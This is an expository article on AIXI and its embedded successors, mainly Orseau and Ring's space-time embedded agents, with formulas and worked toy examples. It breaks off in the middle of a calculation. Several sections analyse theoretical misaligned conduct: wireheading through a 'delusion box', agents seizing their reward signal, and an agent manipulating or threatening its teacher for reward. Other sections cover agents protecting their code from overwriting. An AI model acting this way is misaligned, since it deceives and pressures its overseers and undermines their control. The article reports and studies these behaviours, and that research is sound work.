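# Embedded successors to AIXI: space-time embedded intelligence, reflective variants and infra-Bayesian physicalism

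## AIXI and six objections to an agent outside its world

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and developed it in a 2005 book. He wanted a single formula to specify what an agent with unlimited computing power should do in a world it initially knows almost nothing about. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) calls AIXI a gold standard that practical programs should aim for.

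The agent in this formula is outside the world it acts on. It sends actions to the world and receives percepts from it, and nothing else passes between them. Such an agent is called Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. People, animals and robots are embedded agents: they are parts of the world they act on, made of the same matter and governed by the same laws. Since 2012, several researchers have tried to rebuild AIXI as an embedded agent, starting from Hutter's definition or from its faults. They include Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who proposed space-time embedded intelligence; Benja Fallenstein and colleagues, who developed reflective variants of AIXI; and Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who developed infra-Bayesian physicalism.

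### The loop of actions and percepts

The agent and its environment interact in numbered time steps. At step $k$ the agent sends an action $a_k$ to the environment, which returns a percept $e_k$. A percept consists of an observation $o_k$ (a camera image, say) and a numerical reward $r_k$. The agent's lifetime ends with step $m$. The history is the record of actions and percepts so far. A policy, written $\pi$, maps histories to actions, or to probabilities over actions. An environment, written $\mu$, fixes the probability of each possible next percept given the history and the latest action.

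Shane Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), illustrate the loop with a game. A player guesses how many heads (0, 1 or 2) will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is 0 or 1 dollar. With fair coins, guessing 1 wins half the time and either other guess wins a quarter of the time, so "always guess 1" is the best policy. With biased coins, another guess may be better, and a good learner would notice the bias and switch. Legg and Hutter stress that the framework assigns roles to the agent and environment but doesn't specify how either works inside. This makes the framework very general, but it also causes problems, because nothing in it requires the agent to be made of anything.

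### A prior over every computable world

AIXI is a Bayesian agent for an unknown environment. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program can produce, and it updates their weights as percepts come in. Shorter programs start with more weight, following Occam's razor. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but Legg and Hutter point out that the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives those four numbers, followed by 58. Both rules fit the data equally well, so only a preference for simplicity can decide between them.

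Kolmogorov complexity turns "simple" into a number. Fix a universal machine $U$, a computer that can run any program. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a few words of code ("print 0 a trillion times") produce it, while a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. An environment has a complexity too, the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The choice of $U$ matters less than one might fear: by the invariance theorem, which *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) restates, another machine changes Kolmogorov complexity only by a constant, and for a deterministic computable sequence it changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. (This is a guarantee about prediction.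 It does not cover actions.)

A program of length $\ell$ gets weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The universal prior assigns each string the total weight of all programs whose output begins with that string. Ray Solomonoff devised it in the 1960s for predicting sequences. It is a semimeasure, a probability assignment whose total may be less than 1. After the string 01, for example, a hypothesis might give probability 0.5 to another 0 and 0.3 to another 1. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that the program never prints anything more.

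Hutter needed a version for the loop, with hypotheses that react to what the agent does. In the notation of Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the universal environment mixture is

$$\xi^{AI}(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

The left side is the probability of percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the agent takes actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The right side is the average of that probability over all hypotheses $\nu$, weighted by $w_\nu$, for which $2^{-K(\nu)}$ is a usual choice. The double bar means that each percept may depend on earlier actions but never on later ones, and that the actions are inputs with no probability of their own. The mixture therefore doesn't model where the actions come from, whereas Solomonoff's prior, given the whole history, would predict them as well.

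### AIXI in one line

With these pieces Hutter writes the agent as a single expression:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. $q$ stands for a program that models the environment, and $\ell(q)$ for its length in bits. The condition under the last sum selects the programs that print exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$ when the machine $U$ runs them on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The sum of their weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ measures how plausible those percepts are under those actions. The square bracket is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. To its left, maximisation and summation alternate. $\sum_{o_m r_m}$ averages over the possible last percepts, $\max_{a_m}$ selects the best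 last action, and so on back to the present, where $\arg\max_{a_k}$ returns the action with the highest total. The past is already fixed, so any program that would have printed a different past drops out of the sum, and AIXI learns only by this elimination.

A toy case shows why the two operations have to alternate. Suppose only two programs remain and the agent has two moves to make. One program is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent plays left; the other is 5 bits long and gives a reward of 1 whenever it plays right. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. The best plan fixed in advance is "left, left", which gets a reward of 2 in the first world and nothing in the second, for a weighted total of 2 × 1/8 = 8/32. But AIXI sees a percept between its two moves. If left is rewarded, it plays left again; if not, it knows it is in the second world and plays right, which adds 1 × 1/32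 and brings the total to 9/32. Opening with right and then reacting gives only 6/32, so AIXI opens with left.

Hutter argues that AIXI is in this sense a mathematical solution to the problem of general intelligence, but that it is a definition and not an algorithm. Its actions are only limit-computable, which means that a program can print guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but there is no general way to confirm that they have settled. Wyeth and Hutter say that the exact version, with no tolerance for small errors, may be even harder to compute.

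### The same formula as a score

Legg turned the construction round. Where AIXI is the policy that does best on average over all computable environments, his universal intelligence measure takes any policy whatever and reports how well it does on that average:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The score of a policy $\pi$, written Upsilon of $\pi$, is the sum over computable environments $\mu$ of the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$, the total reward the policy can expect in $\mu$. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in every environment at 1, which keeps the sum finite. If the two toy worlds were the only ones, and each reward were 1/2 to respect that limit, "always left" would score 8/64 and AIXI 9/64. AIXI has the highest possible score, almost by definition.

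Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is only asymptotically computable, so a practical test has to approximate it. For the embedded proposals, the measure's form matters more than its computability, because a score can rank things other than AIXI, such as a finite program. Two of the later proposals are scores of this kind that replace $\pi$ with a different object.

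### Six objections

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the Cartesian picture with Alexei, a character playing a video game. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei, who sees the screen, presses buttons and can hold every possible game in his head. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than it and made of the same parts, and there is no clear boundary between her and the rest of it.

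Much of AIXI's appeal depends on realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. Some guarantees about prediction hold without it. If a hypothesis has prior weight 1/1024, a Bayesian mixture's total log loss will never exceed that hypothesis's by more than 10 bits, whatever the world is like. But Demski and Garrabrant report that the existing optimality results for actions all assume realizability. An embedded agent isn't justified in assuming it, because a world that contains the agent is at least as complicated as the agent.

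The objections to AIXI overlap a good deal. This section separates them into six and names each one, because every later proposal has to address them.

*Self-modelling.* When two AIXIs play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, each player's environment contains the other player. AIXI is harder to compute than any of its own hypotheses, so neither player's hypotheses include the true environment. The same problem arises for a single AIXI in a world that contains the machine running it. Hutter leaves open whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of its own algorithm, and how one AIXI would deal with another. Using a computable version of AIXI does not remove the difficulty, because if two agents each run the other's program to predict its move, neither run ends.

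*Modification and death.* A robot controlled by AIXI might drop an anvil on the computer that runs it to see what will happen. In AIXI's formula, another $\max$ follows every percept, including a view of the falling anvil, so an intact AIXI keeps choosing actions until step $m$. AIXI can roughly represent the end of experience as a program that stops printing percepts and so adds nothing to future reward. It can also represent a world in which its actions cease to have any effect. But no hypothesis can express that something other than AIXI's own rule will pick the actions after the blow. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger (2014) makes the same point about memory, arguing that AIXI stays confident that damage to its body will never corrupt its memories.

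*Self-location.* A physicist's description of the world does not mention which camera is yours. AIXI's hypotheses have to, since their only output is a stream of percepts. So a program that simulates the whole of physics needs an additional piece of code, a bridge rule, to find the agent's sensors in the simulation and to feed its actions in at the right place. Take a world with 1,024 cameras that are equally easy to point at. Saying which one is the agent's takes 10 bits, and those 10 bits cut the weight of the hypothesis by a factor of 1,024, although they describe nothing in the world except where the agent sits. Demski and Garrabrant describe AIXI's environment as having a slot that the agent fits into. The slot is part of the hypothesis from the beginning, and physics has no such thing. (The price of bridge rules, and the ways in which a hostile simulation could exploit them, are a topic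 of their own.)

*Values about the world.* AIXI's reward arrives as part of its percept. Suppose a teacher presses a reward button whenever a robot has cleaned a room. A future in which the room is clean and the teacher presses the button has the same value as one in which the room is filthy and the robot has taped the button down. The second case is called wireheading, and the formula does not count it as a failure. One repair, which Demski and Garrabrant credit to Daniel Dewey, replaces the reward with a utility function that the agent applies to its observations. This removes the incentive to seize a reward signal. However, someone still has to write the function, and it can distinguish a clean room from a filthy one only as far as the observations do.

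*Limited computation.* With 4 actions, 10 possible percepts and 20 steps to go, the alternating maximisation ranges over $40^{20}$ futures, about $10^{32}$, and for each of them AIXI needs a sum over programs that no computer can finish. The model assumes that all this happens between one time step and the next, on a machine outside the world. A robot defusing a bomb cannot think like that, since the fuse burns while it deliberates. Approximations do exist, and Hutter reports one that learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error. Demski and Garrabrant object to unlimited computation because it removes some of the problems that an embedded agent has to solve, such as what to believe about a mathematical question before working out the answer, and not because AIXI is impossible to run. Legg's score also leaves out computation, as it ranks policies without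 regard to what it takes to compute them. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* proposes instead to fix a machine and look for the highest-scoring program of at most $n$ bits, which is close to what other writers call bounded optimality.

*Copies and counterfactuals.* Two copies of one agent sit in separate rooms, each with two buttons. Button A pays $1 to the copy that presses it, and button B pays $3 to the other copy. The copies run the same program on the same percepts, so they will press the same button, and both earn more if they press B. An AIXI-like agent facing this for the first time treats its action as an input it can vary while everything else stays fixed. If the other copy's choice doesn't depend on that input under the agent's hypotheses, pressing A earns the agent $1 more than pressing B whatever the other copy does, so it presses A. Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor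 has filled a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice, has the same structure.

Giving up free inputs also creates a problem. If an agent can work out from its own program that it will take a 10-dollar note and leave a 5-dollar note, the probability that it takes the 5 is zero. Ordinary conditioning then gives zero divided by zero as the expected result of taking the 5. AIXI avoids this problem because it has no beliefs about its own actions.

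### How far learning from percepts goes

The standard defence of AIXI is that it can learn most of this. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, rewarded partly by a teacher and partly for having a charged battery and undamaged limbs. It would begin with almost no knowledge and need guidance, much as children do. Without a teacher, he says, it would run out of battery. He lists as an open question whether it could learn self-preservation or would need some of it built in. Bensinger's post considers a version of this defence in which a human watches AIXI and uses buttons to lower its reward as it begins to lift the anvil, so that it learns to leave anvils alone.

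A fair amount of this works. If someone crosses the robot's wires so that the "left arm" command moves the right arm, AIXI will learn the change, because the result is just another computable environment. Nobody has to tell AIXI where its camera is, because it rules out programs that read percepts from the wrong place when they mispredict. The bits that encode the bridge rule still count in the prior, but in practice a Cartesian learner seems able to mostly handle self-location.

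Death is a harder case. Bensinger's post replies that punishment comes too late once the anvil has landed, and that some dangers give no earlier sign. This is true of any learner. Legg and Hutter describe a stranger who lays out twenty 10-dollar notes and points to them one at a time. He hands over the note if you say yes and keeps it if you say no, but if you say yes in the thirteenth round, he shoots you. They still count saying yes as the intelligent choice. The flaw specific to AIXI appears when there is a warning. Suppose that engineers tamper harmlessly with its hardware for an hour and it issues foolish actions. A person would conclude that brains affect choices and that anvils are bad for brains. In AIXI's history the foolish actions are inputs, and inputs are no evidence about what produced them. If the history instead records the actions AIXI had computed, the tampering looks like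 a faulty body and AIXI can learn from it. What AIXI can learn therefore depends heavily on which actions the history records, although this choice looks unimportant in the formula.

Learning makes the problem of values worse, because better knowledge of the world makes it easier for an agent to take control of its reward signal. Demski and Garrabrant expect any reward maximiser that understands its situation to try this. Hutter thinks AIXI would probably not drug itself by hacking its reward, since an early death would mean little reward in the long run. But that argument covers only the ways of taking over the reward that shorten AIXI's life, and in the same list he describes AIXI manipulating or threatening its teacher to get more reward.

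Percepts cannot solve the problems of self-modelling or limited computation. Evidence shifts weight among AIXI's existing hypotheses, but it cannot add new ones or reduce the computation required. Percepts can partly solve the problem of copies, but only over many rounds. After enough rounds with the two buttons, AIXI could well adopt a short program that predicts a reward of 3 for B and 1 for A, and start pressing B without knowing that a copy of it exists. If a predictor shows the agent its forecast before the agent moves, the forecast is a percept that depends on a later action, which the definition of an environment forbids. AIXI can then believe that the predictor is responding to its past behaviour, but not to the choice it is about to make.

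## An agent whose code and memory the environment can rewrite

In 2011 and 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published four papers that move AIXI into its environment in stages. They first let the environment read the agent's code, then rewrite the code, then rewrite the agent's memory. The fourth paper combines these changes in a single definition. In the first three papers the agent keeps its unlimited computing power, so any failure comes from its new exposure to the environment.

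### Four agents and a tempting offer

The papers compare four variants of AIXI. Each has a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to every history, and a horizon function, which weights each future step. The reward-seeking agent is AIXI itself, with the latest reward as its utility. The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the value. The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 for every observation it predicts correctly. The knowledge-seeking agent prefers histories that are improbable under its prior $\rho$, with $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, because such histories rule out many environments.

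In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let these agents modify their own code and gave the environment read-only access to it. Their test case is the simpleton gambit, which LessWrong's glossary entry *Simpleton Gambit* defines as an offer that lets the agent earn more than it could in any other way if it turns itself into a program that only ever takes one default action. A utility maximiser accepts. If a simpleton earns 1 per step forever and a thinking agent earns 0.7, the agent gains nothing by continuing to think. But an agent that accepts when the offer isn't real gets a low payoff and can't correct the mistake. Mortality enters the theory here because an agent can now change into something that no longer pursues its utility function.

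### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau next gave the agents control over their own inputs. Along with each ordinary action, the agent sends a small program to a "delusion box", which runs the program on the next observation and gives the agent the result. The box models wireheading and similar shortcuts.

Let $P$ be the agent's estimated probability that such a box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 is worth at least $P$, and leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The reward-seeking agent therefore uses the box at the latest when $P > 1/(2-\bar r)$, which is 2/3 if $\bar r = 1/2$. The goal-seeking agent's threshold is much lower. If the box can fake the goal in 3 steps and reaching it without the box takes 10, a probability above $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128, is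 enough. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to produce a constant sequence and stops making prediction errors.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the delusion box. Orseau told Muehlhauser in an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that an agent can't surprise itself with information it wrote, because it already knows what it wrote. Orseau's 2011 paper *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* also proves that this agent explores optimally in the long run for a class of horizon functions, but the proof covers only deterministic worlds. Orseau said in the interview that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever in a noisy world, and that he was working with Tor Lattimore and Hutter on a version without this fault.

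So far the agents risk nothing by deluding themselves. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment overwrite the agent's code, while an infinitely fast device outside the world executes the current code. For comparison, they add a survival agent, whose utility is 1 as long as its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the only two possible programs are the reward-seeking agent's own code and a simpleton that sets the box to show no reward. The agent's reward is 1 at every step while its code is intact and 0 after an overwrite, so its utility function is the same as the survival agent's. The argument covers only this two-program case and an agent that already knows its environment, though Ring and Orseau expect a similar result to hold more widely. They call their results "statements" backed by "arguments", and claim few theorems.

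A survival agent can also fail to discover that a harmful action has become safe. Suppose an environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent chooses action 0, then restores it. After enough experience, the agent never chooses 0 again, even if the action later becomes harmless.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are in a worse position than the reward-seeking agent, because they must replace everything they see to benefit from the box. The reward-seeking agent replaces only its reward and can keep watching for threats. The goal-seeking agent may first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then delude itself. The prediction-seeking agent has to choose between learning about dangers, which leads to prediction errors, and using the box, which stops it from seeing them. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but survival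 alone has no value to it if nothing in the world can still surprise it.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That seems a generous reading of their result, because the agent doesn't deceive itself but also places no value on a clean room.

### Counterfeit memories

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the environment rewrite the agent's recorded history but not its code. The agent's one obvious check is to run its own policy on the recorded observations. If the policy would have chosen a different action from the recorded one at any point, the record is false.

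An environment can defeat this check by cutting the record short. Suppose it lets the agent live through 10 steps, deletes the last 5 from memory, changes the last remaining observation, and then repeats the process. Every action in the record is still one the policy would have taken, but half of the agent's life is missing, and the number of alterations grows in proportion to the time lived.

With a reliable watch, the agent would notice missing steps, so the environment would have to forge records of the full length. To do that, it must compute what the agent would have done. This is possible for the prediction-seeking agent, which soon predicts perfectly in a world that shows only 0s or only 1s and then settles into computable behaviour. An environment can compute the agent's history in both worlds and swap one for the other at every step, forever. The reward-seeking agent can be fooled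 in the same way, because in some environments it stops exploring and its behaviour becomes computable. The knowledge-seeking agent's actions stay unpredictable, so an environment can fool it only finitely often, although Orseau and Ring acknowledge that they haven't ruled out forgeries made by mechanically transforming the true record. They leave the goal-seeking agent out of this analysis.

Their clearest theorem shows that when the environment controls the agent's memory, there are environments in which every deterministic policy does worse than choosing at random. One such environment resets the agent's memory to the same state after each of the first two steps and records the agent's second action. From the third step on, it gives a reward of 1 for any other action. If the agent repeats its second action, it gets no reward and the environment resets its memory again. A deterministic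 agent always does the same thing in the same memory state, so it earns 0 forever. An agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability earns 1/2 on average. (The paper gives this average as one divided by the number of actions, which is right for two. With four it would be 3/4, which makes the theorem stronger.) AIXI is deterministic, which is a disadvantage here but not when its memory is trustworthy.

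An agent that knows its memory may be false can't easily work out what to believe, because the calculation is circular. To choose an action, it has to simulate its future self, which won't know its past and so has to consider every past that could have led to its memory, including the choices it made there. Orseau and Ring avoid the circularity by treating all earlier action sequences of a given length as equally likely. The probability of a memory is then a sum over the environments, times and action sequences that produce it, with less weight for later times. An environment that only copies the agent's actions into its memory gets little weight given a 20-bit memory, since only one of the $2^{20}$ possible action sequences produces it. Orseau and Ring concede that there may be no canonical way to assign these probabilities.

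### The best program for a given machine

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, begin with the shortage of computation that the earlier papers set aside. They borrow a definition from Stuart Russell, who proposed bounded optimality in 1995. Fix a machine $M$ and let $\Pi^M$ be the set of programs it can run. At each step the machine runs the program for a fixed slice of time, say 0.01 seconds, and continues from where the last slice ended. If the program hasn't produced an action by the end of the slice, the machine takes a default action. The boundedly optimal program is the one with the best average result over a set $Q$ of environments with probabilities $p(q)$:

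$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi^M} \sum_{q \in Q} p(q)\, V(\pi, q)$$

A robot must defuse a bomb whose fuse burns for 100 time slices. One program always finds the right wire but needs 200 slices. Another uses a rule of thumb that takes 10 slices and is right 80 per cent of the time. Legg's measure ignores computing time, so it scores the first program 1 and the second 0.8. Under Russell's definition, the first program scores 0 because the bomb goes off before it finishes.

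Orseau and Ring merge the two measures. They keep Legg's average over a universal mixture of environments $\rho$, and they restrict the candidates to programs that finish each step within $\tilde t$ computation steps and $\tilde l$ bits of memory, including the program's own code. They also let the program replace itself. At step $t$, the policy $\pi_t$ receives only the last observation and outputs a pair, an action $a_t$ and a successor $\pi_{t+1}$. Anything the agent needs to remember, it has to write into its successor. The value of a policy after a history $ao_{<t}$ of actions and observations is

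$$V(\pi_t, ao_{<t}) := \sum_{\langle a_t, \pi_{t+1}\rangle} \pi_t(\langle a_t, \pi_{t+1}\rangle \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid ao_{<t}a_t)\big[\gamma_t u(ao_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, ao_{1:t})\big].$$

The first sum averages over the program's possible outputs, and the second over the environment's possible replies. The bracket adds the utility of this step, weighted by the discount $\gamma_t$, to the value of continuing with the successor. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one maximises only once, over the initial program $\pi_1$, and after that each program just runs its own code. Finding the best $\pi_1$ is uncomputable, but the best $\pi_1$ is itself an ordinary program that runs within the limits.

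In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. Orseau and Ring require no proof, and a program that picks bad successors gets a low score. The highest-scoring program still has to deal with the difficulty of reasoning about its successors. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study this difficulty in a similar model in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They warn that the workable range is narrow, because an agent with too much power to reason about itself falls into inconsistency and one with too little can't make even obviously good changes.

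Everitt (2016) later found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the option of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent's value function accounts for the consequences of self-modification and evaluates the future with the agent's current utility function. The score above meets both conditions, since it depends on the successor's actual behaviour and $u$ never changes. However, the winning program is not guaranteed to calculate this score itself.

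### The environment returns the next policy

Up to this point the agent alone writes its successor. In the next step the environment gets the last word. Orseau and Ring call the result a space-embedded agent, because its code and memory now occupy storage that the environment can read and write. They drop the limits $\tilde t$ and $\tilde l$ for the time being. The best agent is still the best starting program:

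$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi} V(\pi_1, \lambda) \qquad (1)$$

where $\lambda$ is the empty history. The output of the policy is now a pair $a_t = \langle a'_t, \pi'_{t+1}\rangle$, an action and a *proposed* successor. The environment's reply is also a pair, $o_t = \langle o'_t, \pi_{t+1}\rangle$, an observation and the *actual* successor:

$$V(\pi_t, ao_{<t}) := \sum_{a_t} \pi_t(a_t \mid o'_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid ao_{<t}a_t)\big[\gamma_t u(ao_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, ao_{1:t})\big] \qquad (2)$$

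If the environment does not interfere, the agent's actual successor is the one it proposed. An anvil falling on the agent corresponds to an environment that returns a blank, and a software update corresponds to one that returns improved code.

The two parts of $a_t$ never appear separately in the value, so the pair is unnecessary. The environment can find the action somewhere in the proposed code, and it can write a camera reading straight into the code it returns. Equation 3 therefore removes the separate observation and treats the environment's whole output $o_t$ as the next policy:

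$$V(\pi_t, ao_{<t}) := \sum_{a_t} \pi_t(a_t) \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid ao_{<t}a_t)\big[\gamma_t u(ao_{1:t}) + V(o_t, ao_{1:t})\big] \qquad (3)$$

The policy no longer takes an input, because its latest observation is already among its own bits. Equation 4 changes only the notation, writing the environment's output as the policy it is:

$$V(\pi_t, a\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{a_t} \pi_t(a_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi a_{1:t})\big[\gamma_t u(a\pi_{1:t}\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, a\pi_{1:t})\big] \qquad (4)$$

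Equation 5 does the same for the agent's side and renames the action $a_t$ as $\pi'_t$, the proposal:

$$V(\pi_t, \pi\pi'_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi\pi'_{1:t})\big[\gamma_t u(\pi\pi'_{1:t}\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, \pi\pi'_{1:t})\big] \qquad (5)$$

The agent and environment take turns writing to a single block of memory, which replaces the loop of actions and percepts. The utility function still scores the true history, but the agent has only what its current code contains, so false memories need no special treatment.

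A three-step example illustrates the equations. Suppose the block can hold a "worker", which earns utility 1 per step, or a "guard", which earns 0.8. After each worker step, the environment blanks the block with probability 1/2, and a blank block earns nothing from then on. The environment never blanks a guard. Three worker steps are worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 on average, and three guard steps are worth 2.4. The best initial program is a guard that proposes a second guard, which in turn proposes a worker for the last step, when blanking can no longer reduce utility. This program scores 2.6. A calculation in AIXI's manner, which assumes that the agent's own rule stays in control throughout, would value the worker at 3 and choose it.

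### No agent is best everywhere

Orseau and Ring show that when the environment can read an agent's code, no agent is asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. For any reward-seeking agent $\pi$, let $q_{\bar\pi}$ be the environment that reads the agent's initial code and gives reward 0 at every step if that code is $\pi$, and reward 1 at every step otherwise. After $n$ steps, $\pi$ has received a total reward of 0 and any other agent has received $n$, so the gap in average reward stays at 1. Since $\pi$ was arbitrary, the same argument applies to every agent.

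A Cartesian environment can't do this, because it receives only the agent's actions, so two programs that act alike must earn the same reward. Here, adding one unused line to $\pi$ is enough to raise the reward from 0 to 1. AIXI can also get stuck in inferior behaviour, but because it is ignorant of the world, whereas $\pi$ could have complete information about $q_{\bar\pi}$ and still earn nothing. One could exclude such environments as unfair, but it isn't obvious where to stop, because people do treat programs differently depending on what they read in the code.

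An agent can still have the best *average* score. An environment that singles out $\pi$ has to contain a description of $\pi$, so under a simplicity prior, an environment hostile specifically to a program with a complexity of 1,000 bits has a weight of roughly $2^{-1000}$. Its effect on the total is negligible, but only because of the prior. A different $\rho$ could give a large weight to an environment hostile to any chosen program. "The best agent" therefore means the best agent relative to a particular $\rho$, with no guarantee that it will eventually catch up in every environment. Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of $\rho$ as a universal mixture biased by everything people know about the real world.

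### What stays outside the world

Space embedding resolves the objection about modification and death. The hypotheses in $\rho$ can now include one that AIXI lacked, in which other code, or none, chooses the actions after the blow. The agent can in principle also predict that its programmers will give it new sensors next week. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the Cartesian framework is still fairly safe as long as nothing can damage, age or drug the brain. That is a poor assumption for a program that anyone with access to its computer can edit.

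The objection about limited computation still stands. The environment stores and changes a space-embedded agent's code, but a separate machine with unlimited power runs it and returns the complete result before the environment takes its next step. The code may even be uncomputable. Bringing back the limit $\tilde t$ would cap the computation at an amount fixed in advance, but nothing in the environment, including the agent's own actions, could slow the machine down or speed it up.

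## An agent computed by its environment

Orseau and Ring's last step removes the outside machine that runs a space-embedded agent's code. A real processor is as much a part of the world as the memory is. A space-time-embedded agent is a program that the environment runs, so the environment's laws determine what the code does, how fast it runs, and whether the computer keeps working.

### Removing the outside machine

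In equation 5, the policy proposes new contents $\pi'_t$ for the shared block of memory with probability $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$, and something outside the world has to run the code to produce that proposal. Orseau and Ring give the job to the environment:

$$V(\pi\pi'_{<t}\pi_t) := \sum_{\pi'_t} \rho'(\pi'_t \mid \pi\pi'_{<t}\pi_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi\pi'_{1:t})\big[\gamma_t u(\pi\pi'_{1:t}\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi\pi'_{1:t}\pi_{t+1})\big] \qquad (6)$$

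The new symbol $\rho'$ is the probability that a block containing $\pi_t$ turns into one containing $\pi'_t$ under the environment's laws. On a reliable computer, code written to propose a guard produces one almost every time. If the computer overheats or loses power, the same code produces something else. Equation 5 cannot represent this difference, because $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$ is by definition what the code computes when it runs correctly.

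Both probabilities now belong to the environment, so equation 7 multiplies them into a single one, $\rho''$, for the pair of changes:

$$V(\pi\pi'_{<t}\pi_t) := \sum_{\pi'_t\pi_{t+1}} \rho''(\pi'_t\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi\pi'_{<t}\pi_t)\big[\gamma_t u(\pi\pi'_{1:t}\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi\pi'_{1:t}\pi_{t+1})\big] \qquad (7)$$

There is no longer any reason to separate the proposal from the result. Orseau and Ring treat the pair as one new state of the block, call it $\pi_t$, and write $\rho$ again for $\rho''$:

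$$V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big] \qquad (8)$$

The value of a history is an average over the possible next states. Each next state contributes its discounted utility plus the value of the history that now includes it. The best agent is the best first state, subject to a limit of $\tilde l$ bits on its length:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

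Orseau and Ring describe two models of such a world. The first is a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes the agent's tape like any other working memory, with no special interface between the agent and the rest of the world. Adding another agent only requires another tape.

The other picture is a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off, where a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The initial program is a square of cells that the programmers may set, 10 by 10 if $\tilde l = 100$. The surrounding cells may start in any state. Suppose the utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives somewhere in the square, and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. The best initial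 square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. If gliders arrive in complicated ways, that square may need machinery that learns to avoid them.

### Heart and shield

A much smaller world is enough to work through equation 8. The agent has two cells, a heart and a shield. At each step a glider arrives with probability 1/2. It destroys the shield if there is one, and otherwise the heart. These rules are the whole of $\rho$:

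| State now | Next state without a glider | Next state with a glider |
|---|---|---|
| heart and shield | heart and shield | heart alone |
| heart alone | heart alone | empty |
| empty | empty | empty |

The utility is 1 after each step that the heart survives, with weight 1/3 on each of three steps. The calculation is easiest from the end. With one step left, heart and shield together are worth 1/3, because a single glider can't reach the heart. A heart alone is worth half that, 1/6. With two steps left, the shielded heart earns 1/3 for certain and then has an equal chance of being in either state, so it is worth 1/3 + (1/3 + 1/6)/2 = 7/12. The bare heart is worth (1/3 + 1/6)/2 = 1/4. With all three steps to go, the values are:

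$$V(\text{heart and shield}) = \tfrac13 + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac7{12} + \tfrac14\right) = \tfrac34, \qquad V(\text{heart alone}) = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac13 + \tfrac14\right) = \tfrac7{24} \approx 0.29$$

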